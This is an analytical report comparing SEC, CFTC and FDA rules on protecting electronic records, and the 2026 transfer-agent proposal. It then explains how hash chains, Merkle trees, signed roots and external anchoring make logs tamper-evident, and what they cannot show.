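The SEC rejected the CFTC's wording, "appropriate systems and controls", mainly because it describes the design of a system but sets no testable result. WORM and the audit trail both require a "specific and testable outcome". For the audit trail, that outcome is the ability to produce modified or deleted records in their original form.

That description is fair but incomplete. An examiner can create a dummy record, change it, and ask the firm to recover the first version. A system that discards old versions will fail, and no one needs to debate what is appropriate. The test is valuable because many records are presumably lost through poor design rather than fraud.

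In the blotter example, the test alone would not catch the administrator. The examiner would also need to know the original figure from another source, or ask who can edit the trail and what would reveal an edit. Those last two questions are about systems and controls, so the CFTC's wording, though vague, directs an examiner to a weakness that the SEC's test can miss. The SEC's fourth item, which refers to security, covers some of the same questions.

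The SEC's other argument, that a general principle might add nothing to existing law, weakens its case for the audit trail. If existing law already requires a firm to produce the original 1,000-share entry, it already requires the outcome that the SEC singled out as the audit trail's advantage. The audit trail clearly adds a record of who made each change and when, which is useful but a smaller addition than the SEC's contrast with general principles suggests.

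### Does the option mandate a technology?

The Financial Services Institute told the SEC that the audit-trail option "mandates specific technology requirements and electronic formats". The claim about formats does not match the rule's text, which names no file format. The SEC declined to name one when a commenter invited it to.

The complaint about technology is partly right. A firm that keeps a full copy of its database from every night could produce an original record after somebody had modified or deleted it, which is the result the SEC said it wanted. The firm would still fail the audit-trail option, because nightly copies don't show who changed an entry or when. (If it locked the copies against any change, it might qualify under WORM.) The rule therefore requires certain functions in addition to the outcome, but it doesn't require a particular product, and several kinds of software could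 supply those functions.

Defenders of the rule can reasonably answer that the person and the time are also results, and that investigators badly need them. In the Wells Fargo case, the staff spent much of its effort establishing when Wolf had added her two sentences. On this view, the Institute was objecting to how much information the rule requires, but presented this as an objection about technology.

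Other parts of the industry were satisfied. SIFMA (2022), which had petitioned for general principles five years earlier, applauded the final rule for replacing "antiquated technology-specific rules" and for "allowing for the inevitable future". Trade groups usually praise rules that cut their members' costs, so this is weak evidence that the rule is neutral. SIFMA had also won specific changes. It had argued that the SEC's proposed requirement for a separate backup system was not neutral, and the final rule lets firms use other kinds of redundancy if these protect access at least as well.

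### Will the audit trail age as WORM did?

In *Worms and Dinosaurs*, SEC commissioner Hester Peirce (2021) welcomed the end of the WORM-only rule but asked whether the proposed system requirements were "in fact technologically neutral". When the SEC adopted the rule, she called the audit trail a viable and cheaper alternative in a statement that the SEC lists as *Burying the Technologically Primitive WORM*. According to the trade publication FTF News, she also said she feared "audit trail is to 2022 what WORM was to 1997". She noted that many people in 1997 probably thought a non-rewriteable format was a durable standard, but the SEC had to revisit it six years later.

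The way the SEC chose the new standard offers some evidence for her comparison. In announcing the amendments, the SEC (2022) said that the audit trail would help systems "more closely align with current electronic recordkeeping practices". RegEd had told the SEC that vendors typically already kept logs with these data points, which made the option cheap to adopt. Sidley had observed that WORM was not standard in the data storage industry, so broker-dealers' costs had not fallen as others' had. But optical disks were also current practice when the SEC wrote the 1997 rule. A requirement that matches current products can look neutral just because nobody yet sells a product that fails it.

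The 2022 text also has some advantages over the old one. Firms have two options and can combine them, whereas the 1997 rule required WORM "exclusively". Phrases such as "if applicable" leave room for systems that work differently. The SEC also removed or limited most of the clauses that depended on physical disks.

The rule could still become dated because its audit trail requirement assumes that a record has a stored original, which identifiable people or processes then modify or delete. Peirce mentioned in 2021 that broker-dealers increasingly show customers "dynamically generated content". An account balance that software recalculates each time someone views it has no stored original in the ordinary sense. The rule works for now because it applies only to records that other rules specify, such as the daily blotter. It would work less well if regulators came to need the calculated screens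 themselves.

Peirce's alternative was a rule that "specified the objective we expected firms to achieve" and let them find the best technology. Her position is closer to the SEC's than it sounds, because she wanted firms to be capable of doing what the audit-trail rule expected of them, which she described as identifying changes and reconstructing earlier versions. An examiner could test whether a firm can do both. A rule that stated those two results, without the term "audit trail" or the list of contents, would answer much of her objection and still be more specific than "appropriate systems and controls". The nightly database copies would remain a hard case, because the rule would have to specify whether identifying a change includes identifying the person who made it.

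It is too early to know whether her prediction will come true, because firms have had to comply with the amended rule only since May 2023.

### What the SEC expected it to cost

The SEC made the following estimates for firms that built a new system:

| System | Cost to build | Cost per year | Firms that the SEC expected to build one |
|---|---|---|---|
| WORM, large firm | $10 million | $1.2 million | None |
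| Audit trail, large firm | $1 million | $120,000 | 20 |
| Audit trail, small firm | $100,000 | $12,000 | 80 |

A backup would add 25% to each audit-trail figure. For all 100 firms together, this comes to $35 million initially and $4.2 million a year.

These cost estimates are not very reliable. The WORM figures come from the trade associations that petitioned against the WORM requirement. For the audit trail, the SEC relied on industry feedback that costs would be substantially lower, then used exactly a tenth of the WORM figures without showing any further calculation. It also counted all 854 broker-dealers with at least $10 million in assets as large, though 532 of them had less than $100 million. A firm with $10 million in assets would hardly spend as much on storage as the largest firms do, so the WORM figure for large firms can only describe those near the top of the range.

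If the figures are roughly right for those firms, a firm that stopped paying $1.2 million a year for WORM storage could recover the cost of a new audit-trail system and its backup in about 14 months. The saving may come later, because the firm has to keep its old records in WORM storage for the rest of their retention period or move them.

The SEC could not estimate the industry-wide saving because it had no data on how many firms ran a separate system for WORM. This is a serious gap in its analysis, since the cost of duplicate systems was a main reason for the amendment. It is still fairly clear that the amendment saves money overall, because firms can keep WORM and those that switch presumably expect to gain.

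### How many firms have switched?

The forecast of 100 new systems among 3,508 broker-dealers leaves out firms that could switch without building one, so it doesn't measure uptake. The SEC thought that most large firms already had systems that met the audit-trail requirement or could adjust their systems to meet it. Such a firm could switch by changing some settings and retiring its WORM storage.

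The amendment made it harder to tell how many firms have adopted the audit-trail option. It ended the duty to notify the examining authority before using electronic storage, and those notices would have been an obvious source for a count. The SEC also confirmed that a firm need not tell it about a move from WORM to an audit trail. Firms did have to file new undertakings with their examining authorities, but these show who will produce the records, not necessarily which option protects them.

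In September 2025 the SEC published a notice (2025-18877) asking for comments on extending its approval to collect information under Rule 17a-4. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the notice, *SEC Keeps Broker Record Rules Amid Fewer Firms* (2025), the number of active broker-dealers had fallen to 3,298. The summary gives paperwork estimates, including one for an expected 100 new registrants over three years, but not the number of firms that have adopted an audit trail. Its figures call for some care because it reports a total of about 4.8 million hours a year in one place and bases a cost on almost 10 million in another.

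In the summary, the SEC put the average cost of storing documents under the rule at $5,000 per firm, or about $16.5 million for the industry. Fourteen large firms would exceed that total if each paid the petitioners' earlier estimate of $1.2 million for WORM systems. The two estimates probably cover different expenses; otherwise, very few firms pay anything close to the petitioners' figure. It remains unclear how far the industry has moved to audit trails and how much it has saved.

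### The proposals of 2026

The SEC's 2022 amendment to Rule 17a-4 mostly changed how firms must protect records and provide access to them. It did not change which records firms must keep.

The next change for broker-dealers concerns crypto assets. *SEC Notifies White House Of Broker Crypto Rule Proposal* (Corso, 2026) reported on November 5, 2026 that the SEC planned to clarify broker-dealers' financial responsibilities and recordkeeping obligations for these assets. Keely (2026) reported on December 3 that the White House had signed off on the plan. The SEC appears not to have published the proposal by December 4. The reports suggest that it would change what firms must record about digital assets, but neither mentions the choice between WORM and an audit trail.

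Other SEC work concerns different rules, though it may sound like a revision of Rule 17a-4. On November 30, Corso (2026) reported a plan to reduce the recordkeeping duties of investment advisers, who have their own rule. A proposal of September 1 covers transfer agents, the firms that keep registers of security holders, and Mondaq's *The SEC’s Transfer Agent Modernization Proposal* (2026) describes it as technology-neutral. The SEC's *Regulatory Flexibility Agenda* (2026) reflects only the chairman's priorities, so listing a rule there does not commit the other commissioners to it.

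The crypto proposal could still raise the question of integrity indirectly. If a broker-dealer wanted to use a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly) as its official record of a customer's holdings, somebody would have to decide whether the blockchain counts as WORM or as an audit trail. A public blockchain keeps a time-stamped history that is very hard to rewrite, but it identifies the parties by account addresses, and the broker-dealer does not control the system. The SEC has accepted a unique identifier in place of a person's name, so an address might be enough if the firm can link it to an individual. If the SEC has to issue another interpretation to settle this, Peirce's comparison with 1997 will look much stronger.

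## How have other regulators written the same duty, and with what results?

The CFTC dropped its WORM requirement in 2017, five years before the SEC offered broker-dealers an alternative. Its record rule, Regulation 1.31, covers a more varied group than Rule 17a-4 does, including exchanges, clearinghouses, brokers and dealers in futures and swaps, and commercial companies, such as energy firms, that trade derivatives and must keep some records of them. After industry groups petitioned for a change, the CFTC proposed one in January 2017 and received sixteen comment letters, all broadly in favor of modernizing the rule. Both commissioners who voted on the final text in May supported it.

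### What the CFTC removed

The CFTC (2017) removed four requirements from its rule. The old text required firms to keep each electronic record in its native file format, meaning the format in which it was first created, and in WORM storage. Firms also had to hire an outside technical consultant with authority to access their electronic records, and the consultant had to file statements with the CFTC about that access. The fourth requirement was an "audit system", which in this rule meant written procedures and controls that provided accountability for each entry and each later change.

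The native-format requirement could make records harder to preserve. A firm that had to keep a file in a discontinued program's format also had to keep a way to run that program.

CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, asked the CFTC to remove the format, WORM and consultant requirements and withdraw the rest of its proposal. The CFTC went further and rewrote the rule around a general standard that firms must keep records "in a form and manner that ensures" their "authenticity and reliability". For electronic records, the "appropriate systems and controls" must include systems that maintain "security, signature, and data", a phrase the SEC used almost unchanged in its audit-trail option five years later. Firms must also be able to produce the records, even in an emergency, and must keep an inventory of the relevant systems.

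The CFTC proposed replacing the old audit system with a duty to adopt written policies, train staff and monitor compliance. Commenters objected that this duty was new, that it would burden commercial companies, and that mandatory training did not belong in a less prescriptive rule. The CFTC dropped the proposed duty, so the final rule contains neither it nor the old audit system. The CFTC warned that a firm ignores its record duties "at its peril" and that dropping the policy requirement gave nobody a defense.

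### An audit trail in the commentary but not in the text

The proposal would also have required systems to keep the "chain of custody elements" of each record. Several trade groups replied that chain of custody is a standard for evidence in court and does not translate clearly into software requirements. SIFMA added that the proposed definition of a record already covered this, because it included data on how, when and, "if relevant, by whom" a record was created, accessed or modified. The CFTC accepted these points and deleted the phrase. It said the deletion did not change the practical requirement for a "comprehensive audit trail for all electronic regulatory records".

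But the final definition differs from the one SIFMA quoted. It covers data on how and when firms created, formatted or modified their records, but no longer includes the words "by whom" or any reference to access. The CFTC said it revised the definition to exclude drafts, an issue the SEC also faced in 2022, and did not discuss the missing words. An examiner who finds that a trade record was changed can cite the definition to demand the time of the change, but needs the general duty of authenticity or the CFTC's commentary to demand the name of the person who made it.

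The definition may have another gap, because it covers data "produced and stored electronically". If a firm's software overwrites an old figure and logs nothing, the firm may have no such data to keep. The CFTC would presumably answer that such software does not ensure authenticity, and it would probably be right. But that argument depends on the general standard, and the commentary is clearer than the rule about what firms must do.

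### How a CFTC examiner can show a breach

Some parts of Regulation 1.31 are as easy to test as anything in Rule 17a-4. An examiner can ask for the firm's inventory of systems and compare it with the systems in use. She can also request a four-year-old record in a reasonable format of her choice and see whether the firm produces it promptly. Firms must keep most records for five years, and swap records for five years after the swap ends. Electronic records must be readily accessible for the whole period, but paper records for only two years.

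Authenticity is harder to test. Suppose an administrator at a futures broker changes a customer's order from 10 contracts to 100 and rewrites the log to match. The exchange will have its own record of the order, and an examiner who compares the two can show that the broker's record is false. The rule requires the firm to keep records in a way that "ensures" authenticity. On its face, that wording makes the firm responsible for whether its records are authentic, not just for trying to keep them so.

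If there is no outside copy, the examiner can still object to the system without first finding an altered order. She can argue that controls are not appropriate if one person can edit both the orders and their history. The firm can reply that it is small, trusts its administrator and has good passwords. The rule contains no benchmark for settling the argument.

The CFTC chose not to provide a benchmark. It had asked whether it should routinely publish technical guidelines for electronic records. Only the Minneapolis Grain Exchange responded, warning that firms would have to spend money to keep up with changing standards, and the CFTC did not pursue the idea. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, which settles most US securities trades, asked the CFTC to confirm that its storage method was acceptable. The CFTC replied that it was not requiring or endorsing any technology.

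That answer is consistent with neutrality, but a firm may learn only during an examination whether its system is good enough. Broker-dealers who asked the SEC similar questions about WORM did get answers, but only after years.

### What is known about the results

The CFTC predicted that firms would be able to adopt new technology "without further Commission rulemaking". The prediction has held in the sense that the 2017 wording is still in force. But the standard names no technology and sets few tests, so little in it could become obsolete. Its survival is therefore better evidence of how the CFTC drafted it than of whether firms' records are sound.

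The savings are also uncertain, because no commenter gave the CFTC figures on costs or benefits. Futures brokers that were also broker-dealers still needed WORM storage for the records that Rule 17a-4 covered. SIFMA's comment letter also recommended changing the SEC's rule, which the CFTC had no power to do.

### Audit trails in drug manufacturing since 1997

In 1997, the same year the SEC chose WORM, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, chose the audit trail. Its rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" that independently record when operators create, modify or delete a record. Changes must not obscure earlier entries, and a company must keep the trail at least as long as the record. The SEC's 2021 proposal used some of the same language, including "operator entries".

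In 2003 the FDA narrowed its enforcement through a guidance document, *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures — Scope and Application*. Companies had complained that broad readings of the rule would restrict their use of technology, raise costs well beyond what the agency had expected, and discourage innovation without much benefit to public health. The FDA said it would generally not enforce Part 11's audit-trail clause while it re-examined the rule. It advised companies to decide where they needed audit trails by assessing the risks to products and records. Companies still had to obey the underlying manufacturing rules.

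The clause stayed in the regulation unamended, but in practice the guidance turned a testable requirement into something closer to a general principle.

FDA warning letters have since described laboratories that switched off their audit trails or let several analysts share one login. An inspector can confirm the first fault by checking the software's settings. A shared login is a subtler fault, because the software still keeps a complete trail, but every entry names the same user. The SEC's audit-trail option accepts a user identifier in place of a name, so it has the same weakness unless the firm can link each identifier to one person.

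The European Union's equivalent is Annex 11 to its manufacturing rules for medicines. Under the 2011 version, companies should consider audit trails based on a risk assessment and review the trails regularly. The SEC's audit-trail option has no such review duty, so a broker-dealer's trail can go unread for its whole retention period. The European Commission published a much longer draft revision of Annex 11 for comment in 2025.

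### The SEC's earlier rule for transfer agents

The SEC calls a transfer agent's register of owners the master securityholder file. An error in this file can cause an investor to lose a dividend or a vote. The SEC counted 327 registered transfer agents in June 2026, and on September 1 it proposed to rewrite their rules, most of which date from the late 1970s and early 1980s. Comments were due on November 3, according to the National Law Review (2026).

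The provisions on electronic records are newer. In 2001, the same year it defended WORM for broker-dealers, the SEC instead required transfer agents to have controls that would detect attempts to alter a record and a means of recovering altered records. It also set many detailed requirements for media and files. Transfer agents had to label removable disks, give each file a unique name and a sequence number, store separate duplicates, and place the information needed to open the files with an escrow agent.

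The SEC called these amendments technology-neutral in 2001, but its *Transfer Agent Rules* (2026) describes them as "prescriptive, media-specific provisions" and acknowledges that they were guided by the storage methods of the time, including microfiche and optical disks. The SEC made almost the same admission about Rule 17a-4 in 2021.

The proposal would remove the labels, sequence numbers and mandatory escrow but keep detection and recovery in nearly the same words. This is only one rule, but its clauses describing a result have lasted better than those about storage disks.

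### A blockchain under one firm's control

The proposed text lets the transfer agent choose the technology, provided that the agent "maintains at all times exclusive control" over the master securityholder file. A blockchain could therefore serve as all or part of the file. SEC staff had already accepted this in non-binding guidance in May 2025, according to The Defiant's *SEC Proposes Transfer Agent Rules for Blockchain-Based Share Records*, so the proposal would make that position a rule.

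The SEC would allow only one transfer agent to keep the official ownership list for each issue of securities, so that one agent is accountable for it. The SEC says that in its experience, errors increase when several entities share in maintaining the list.

But the condition may exclude the blockchains that are hardest to rewrite. A public blockchain resists alteration because no single firm controls the computers that maintain it. The law firm Jones Day considers it unlikely that a transfer agent could keep its entire file on a network it does not operate (*Recordkeeping in the Blockchain Era*, 2026, republished by Mondaq). If the agent operates every computer in the network, it has exclusive control, but it can also rewrite the history on all of them. Such a blockchain might protect records little better than an ordinary database with an audit trail.

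The proposal's definitions do not include exclusive control, so a more generous reading is possible. A transfer agent might have exclusive control if only its own cryptographic keys could authorize changes to the list, even if someone else ran the computers. The SEC seems to regard the question as open, because it asks commenters how it should treat records on a ledger that the transfer agent does not exclusively control.

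Splitting the file between a blockchain and a private system creates another problem. The proposal requires the file to include each registered holder's full name and mailing address, which few investors would want on a public ledger. According to the Jones Day note on Mondaq, an agent could keep names in a private system and put only share counts, issue dates and wallet addresses on the blockchain. But if somebody linked a wallet to the wrong name in the private system, the official list would show the wrong owner even though the blockchain was unchanged. The private system would therefore need as much protection as the ledger.

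### What an examiner could test

The proposed audit trail must log each time somebody accesses, modifies or deletes a record, or attempts to, with the user's identity and the date and time. The transfer agent must protect the trail with the same controls as the records, including safeguards against unauthorized alteration. Rule 17a-4 has no clause this explicit, and such a clause would help against an administrator who edits both a record and its history. However, the proposal does not say who must be unable to edit the trail, so a firm could still argue that it is reasonable to rely on one trusted administrator.

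The identity requirement may cause trouble because software would carry out many blockchain transfers without a user in the ordinary sense, and the requirement lacks the words "if applicable", which the SEC added for broker-dealers in 2022. The SEC asks whether some systems would be unable to maintain such a trail.

Transfer agents would have to produce records "promptly". The SEC explains that they can usually do so within a few hours and that it would accept a delay of more than one business day only in unusual circumstances, so an examiner can test compliance by timing the response.

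The most useful test may come from the proposal's change to the definition of a "record difference." A transfer agent must already deal with a record difference when, for example, the number of shares in the master securityholder file does not match the control book, a separate record of how many shares exist. The proposal would add mismatches between the file and the transfer journal, the history of issuances, transfers and cancellations, and agents would have to track and resolve them.

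Suppose an investor's only transaction is a purchase of 300 shares, and somebody raises her holding in the file to 500. The file no longer matches the journal, and its total no longer matches the control book. An examiner can find this by adding up the journal entries, even without a reason to suspect anyone. To avoid detection, the person would also have to invent a transfer of 200 shares from another investor, who might notice the loss and complain. Broker-dealers using WORM have no comparable duty to check their live records against the locked ones.

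### Which kind of rule is the proposal?

The SEC's proposal is best classified as a general-principle rule with testable minimum requirements, although the SEC describes its approach as "outcomes-based". The general principle is in the main sentence of the electronic records provision, which requires "reasonable controls to ensure the integrity, accessibility, reproducibility, redundancy, and continuity" of records. This is close to the CFTC wording that the SEC declined to adopt for broker-dealers in 2022. The clauses under that sentence, on the audit trail, retrieval and recovery, set results that an examiner can test.

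The word "reasonable" could affect who is liable. If an intruder destroys a transfer agent's record, the agent may still have complied with this provision if its controls were reasonable. A broker-dealer relying on an audit trail has breached Rule 17a-4 if it cannot re-create the original, however good its controls were. The difference is narrowed by the transfer agent's separate duty to give examiners a "legible, true, complete, and current copy" on demand, since the text of that duty contains no exception for reasonable effort.

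The proposal's neutrality is also open to dispute. The SEC says the amended rule would not require or prohibit any specific technology. But it also advises that a transfer agent's controls "should not include write-prohibitions" that may be incompatible with its ordinary work. That advice is sensible for a list that changes with every transfer, but it steers firms away from write-once (WORM) storage. The SEC calls this proposal "technology-neutral", the same label it used for a rule that required write-once storage.

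### Comparing the regimes

| Regime | Kind of rule | What an examiner can test | Known failure or weak point | Changes to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, WORM (1997) | Testable outcome, drafted with optical disks in mind | Whether anybody can overwrite a stored record | FINRA fined 12 firms in 2016 for using other formats | Interpreted in 2003 and 2019; alternative added in 2022 |
| SEC, audit trail (2022) | Testable outcome | Whether the firm can re-create an original | An administrator may be able to edit the trail | None so far |
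| CFTC, Regulation 1.31 (2017) | General principle | The inventory, retention and prompt production | No benchmark for authenticity; no express duty to record who made a change | None since the 2017 rewrite |
| FDA, Part 11 (1997) | Testable outcome, relaxed by guidance | Whether the trail is on and each login belongs to one person | Disabled trails and shared logins | Audit-trail clause kept; enforcement narrowed in 2003 |
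| SEC, transfer agents (proposed 2026) | General principle with testable minimums | The audit trail, production time, and whether the file matches the journal | Exclusive control may rule out public blockchains | Would replace provisions from 2001 and 2003 |

These differences do not show that one kind of rule produces better records than another. FDA inspectors visit laboratories and look at the computers, whereas securities examiners mostly work from extracts that firms send them. A regulator that inspects more often will find more disabled audit trails, so a long list of known failures may reflect good enforcement. The industries also differ in how easily an outsider can check a record. The exchange has its own copy of a futures order, but a laboratory's test result may exist only on the laboratory's system.

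The number of amendments is a poor measure of how well a rule has held up over time. The SEC twice adapted its WORM requirement to new technology without changing the text, and the FDA used guidance to relax a requirement that remained in its regulations. The CFTC has not changed its text since 2017, but its general standard leaves technical decisions to each firm, and later to each examiner, while the SEC and FDA had to make those decisions in public.

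## How does a tamper-evident log work, and what can it not show?

An administrator who can edit both a record and its history can defeat an ordinary audit trail, and a locked WORM copy reveals the edit only if somebody compares it with the live record. With a tamper-evident log, the firm computes a short value from all its records and gives it to an outsider. If anybody later edits a record, the value recomputed from the records will no longer match the outsider's copy.

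The idea is older than the SEC's 1997 WORM rule. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) started from the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to replace an entry without leaving marks. A notary or manager might also stamp or sign the book regularly, which helps an inventor prove when she had an idea. Digital files carry no such marks, so Haber and Stornetta proposed to "time-stamp the data, not the medium", whereas the SEC's rule relied on a property of the storage.

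### From single hashes to a chain

Suppose a compute operator logs each job when it finishes, and has logged seven jobs in two days:

| Job | Customer | Chips | Hours | Logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 512 | 20 | Monday |
| 2 | B | 64 | 3 | Monday |
| 3 | C | 8,000 | 1,000 | Monday |
| 4 | A | 1,024 | 50 | Monday |
| 5 | D | 256 | 12 | Tuesday |
| 6 | B | 64 | 5 | Tuesday |
| 7 | A | 2,000 | 30 | Tuesday |

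Job 3 is the one a regulator would care about, since it used 8,000 chips for about six weeks. A year later, an administrator changes the recorded number from 8,000 to 800.

The operator starts by computing a hash of every entry. If e3 is the text of the third entry and H is the hash function, then:

```
h3 = H(e3)
```

With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, h3 is 32 bytes long no matter how long the entry is. Changing 8,000 to 800 produces a completely different h3. As long as the function remains secure, nobody can feasibly write a different entry with the same hash.

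A plain list of hashes gives little protection, because the administrator can replace h3 along with the entry, or delete both. A hash chain ties the entries together by computing each value from the one before it:

```
c1 = H(c0 ‖ h1)
c2 = H(c1 ‖ h2)
c3 = H(c2 ‖ h3)
...
c7 = H(c6 ‖ h7)
```

The sign ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end, and c0 is a fixed starting value. When the administrator changes job 3, h3 changes, and so do c3 through c7. Deleting job 3 or swapping it with job 4 would also change c7. A regulator who wrote down c7 on Tuesday can therefore check all seven entries by recomputing the chain and comparing its last value with the recorded one.

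But the administrator can recompute the chain too. If c7 exists only on the operator's machines, he can replace it with the new value, and the log will show no sign of the change. Haber and Stornetta addressed this with a time-stamping service that includes details of each client's request in the certificate it issues to the next client. To backdate a document, the service would have to fake certificates that other people already hold.

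Showing that a job belongs to the chain also takes a lot of data, because the operator must supply the hash of every later entry. In a log of 1,000,000 jobs, that is 500,000 hashes on average, or 16 megabytes.

### The tree and its root

A Merkle tree solves this problem by combining hashes in pairs, then combining the pairs, until a single value remains. That value is the root. For the seven jobs the tree looks like this:

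```
                     root
                 /          \
             h1234            h567
            /     \          /    \
         h12       h34     h56     h7
        /   \     /   \   /   \
       h1   h2   h3   h4 h5   h6
```

The name of each value shows which jobs it covers, and the operator computes them from the bottom up:

```
h12   = H(h1 ‖ h2)       h34  = H(h3 ‖ h4)
h56   = H(h5 ‖ h6)
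h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34)     h567 = H(h56 ‖ h7)
root  = H(h1234 ‖ h567)
```

When the administrator changes job 3, the values h3, h34, h1234 and the root no longer match. The other values stay the same, which makes short proofs possible.

To prove that job 3 is in the log, the operator sends the regulator the entry and three hashes: h4, h12 and h567. The regulator, who already holds the root, then does the following:

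1. She hashes the entry to get h3.
2. She combines h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. She combines h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. She combines h1234 with h567 and compares the result with her root.

If the entry says 800 chips instead of 8,000, the last comparison fails. The operator cannot fix this by sending different hashes, because he would have to find ones that produce a root he can no longer change.

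Each extra level adds one hash to the proof and doubles the number of jobs the tree can hold, so 20 levels are enough for 1,048,576 jobs. A proof for one job in a log of 1,000,000 therefore takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, compared with an average of 16 megabytes for the chain. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) introduced trees into time-stamping for this reason.

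The largest use of such trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. A certificate is a file in which a certification authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a website. If an authority issues one to an impostor, browsers may trust a fake site. According to *Right to History* (2026), the logs now protect billions of certificates. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify the tree used here but add a 0 byte before each entry and a 1 byte before each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

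These proofs also let an operator show the regulator one job without showing her the others, since she receives only hashes of those. But if entries are short and predictable, someone who has h4 and knows the format of the log could hash every plausible combination of customer, chips and hours until one matched. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

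### Proving that the log has only grown

A proof for job 3 shows that the job is in the log behind a given root. The operator needs a separate consistency proof to show that Tuesday's log contains everything from Monday's.

On Monday night the log held four jobs and its root was h1234, which the regulator kept. On Tuesday night the operator gives her a new root and another hash, h567. She computes H(h1234 ‖ h567). If the result equals the new root, Monday's four jobs are still in the log, unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had altered job 3 in the meantime, the hash of the first four jobs would no longer be h1234, and her result would not match the new root.

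The proof is a little longer when the old log ended in the middle of a pair. If the regulator's last root covered only jobs 1 to 3, that root was H(h12 ‖ h3), and the operator must send h3, h4, h12 and h567. The regulator rebuilds the old root from h12 and h3, and then the new root from all four hashes. Since h12 and h3 go into both calculations, the first three jobs must be the same in both logs. Laurie and colleagues give an upper limit on the proof's length, which is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, for 1,000,000 entries.

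A regulator's computer could run this check every night without anyone reading a job record or suspecting the operator of anything. Tree-based logs still depend on somebody checking them, as *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) stresses. If the keeper of a log knows that nobody will audit a particular root, he can alter the entries it covers without being caught. Crosby and Wallach designed their tree mainly to reduce the work of auditing. In their test log of 80 million events, a proof for any one event took about 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average.

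Their design can also show a regulator of computing, for example, which jobs used more than 5,000 chips. Each point in the tree stores its hash and the largest chip count among the jobs below it, and the hashes above it cover both. In the example, h12 would store 512, h34 8,000 and h567 2,000. To answer the regulator, the operator opens only the branch under h34 and sends job 3. The regulator can see that the other branches contain nothing above 5,000, so the operator cannot leave a large job out of the answer. This works only if the chip counts were right when the operator logged the jobs.

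### Signing the root

An operator can sign each root with a secret key. In Certificate Transparency, the signed statement contains the root, the number of entries and the time. If the operator signs two different roots for a log of seven jobs, anyone who holds both signed statements has proof of misconduct that a court or a regulator can check.

Even with the signature, the operator can change job 3, rebuild the tree and sign the new root. Rebuilding a tree of 1,000,000 entries takes about two million hash computations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* says more generally that an append-only log running in the same trust domain as the system it records "does not, by itself, remove the operator from the trust model". A vendor's description of a log as "cryptographically secured" therefore means little until one knows who besides the operator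 holds the roots.

### Lodging the root with an outsider

External anchoring closes this gap. The operator gives each root to somebody he does not control, so any later change to earlier entries conflicts with the value that person holds. The company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995 and has published its current hash in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020). To change an old record unnoticed, a forger would have to replace the newspaper in every library that keeps it. Bayer and colleagues also described an arrangement that would suit a compute operator, in which a company chains its own accounting records and sends only the final value for each period to an outside service.

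An anchor could be a newspaper, a time-stamping company, a public log, a blockchain or the regulator itself. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) compared five ways of anchoring logs of AI agents (AI systems that carry out long series of actions with software tools). They found that only a public blockchain did not require the parties to a dispute to agree beforehand on whom to trust. They accept that a time-stamping authority or a public log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. A record rule can settle whom to trust by naming who receives the roots, so the argument for a blockchain is weak for a regulated operator. A second recipient would still be useful in case the regulator loses a root or the operator disputes it.

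A tamper-evident log is unlikely to be too slow or expensive to run. In the same tests, recording an event took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes of storage. Anchoring 100,000 events on a blockchain in batches of 100 cost $2.30, or less than a quarter of a cent per batch. The system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork (a second version of the log's history) that the researchers tried. This is some evidence that the software works, but the mathematics already implied the result, and the workloads were mostly synthetic.

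Other designs for AI agents combine the same parts. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes sealing the record of a whole agent session with a signature, a trusted time-stamp and a Merkle log. *Right to History* applies a tree log to the actions an agent takes on a computer. Both designs record what an AI system did rather than who used the chips, but they use the same hashing.

### The time between two anchors

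Anchoring protects only what the operator logged before last sending a root to an outside party. If an administrator changes the record of job 3 at 11 p.m. and the operator sends the first root covering that record at midnight, the root covers the false version. Sending roots every hour or every minute shortens the unprotected period but does not remove it.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, found a way to protect entries during this period against an intruder. The logging machine shares a secret key with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the key to compute a check value for an entry, then replaces the key with a hash of itself and destroys the old one:

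```
next key = H("Increment Hash", current key)
```

An intruder who takes over the machine after job 4 finds only the key for job 5. He cannot run the hash function backwards to get the key for job 3, so if he changes that job's entry, he cannot forge a matching check value. The trusted machine kept the first key and can compute all the others, so it will detect the change.

This helps less against the operator, who could copy the first key before the log begins and recompute everything. The scheme assumes that the machine is trustworthy at first and may be taken over later. Crosby and Wallach assume that the keeper of the log is untrustworthy from the start, which is safer when the keeper is also the firm under examination.

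Neither design protects entries written after a takeover. From that point the attacker decides what the machine records.

### Two readers and two logs

An operator could also keep two logs from the beginning. It could show the regulator a log in which job 3 used 800 chips, and show customer C, who wants an accurate bill, one in which the job used 8,000. Each log has its own root, and all its proofs are valid. The regulator and the customer will notice the discrepancy only if they compare roots.

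Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can get around Certificate Transparency's checks in this way. Readers can counter this by exchanging the signed roots they have received, which engineers call gossip, but the standard does not define how. Crosby and Wallach suggest either gossip or publishing each root where every auditor will see the same one.

A rule could require the second solution by making the operator post one root per day in one place that customers and auditors can also read. That place must be tied to one identity. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that a checker needs to know in advance which account posts the log's roots, since an operator with two accounts could post roots for two different histories. If the right account posts two roots for the same period, they treat the earlier one as valid and the later one as evidence of misbehavior.

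### Entries that were false from the start

Suppose the operator falsely recorded on Monday that job 3 used 800 chips. The hash, the tree, the signature and the anchor all cover the false number, so every check will always pass.
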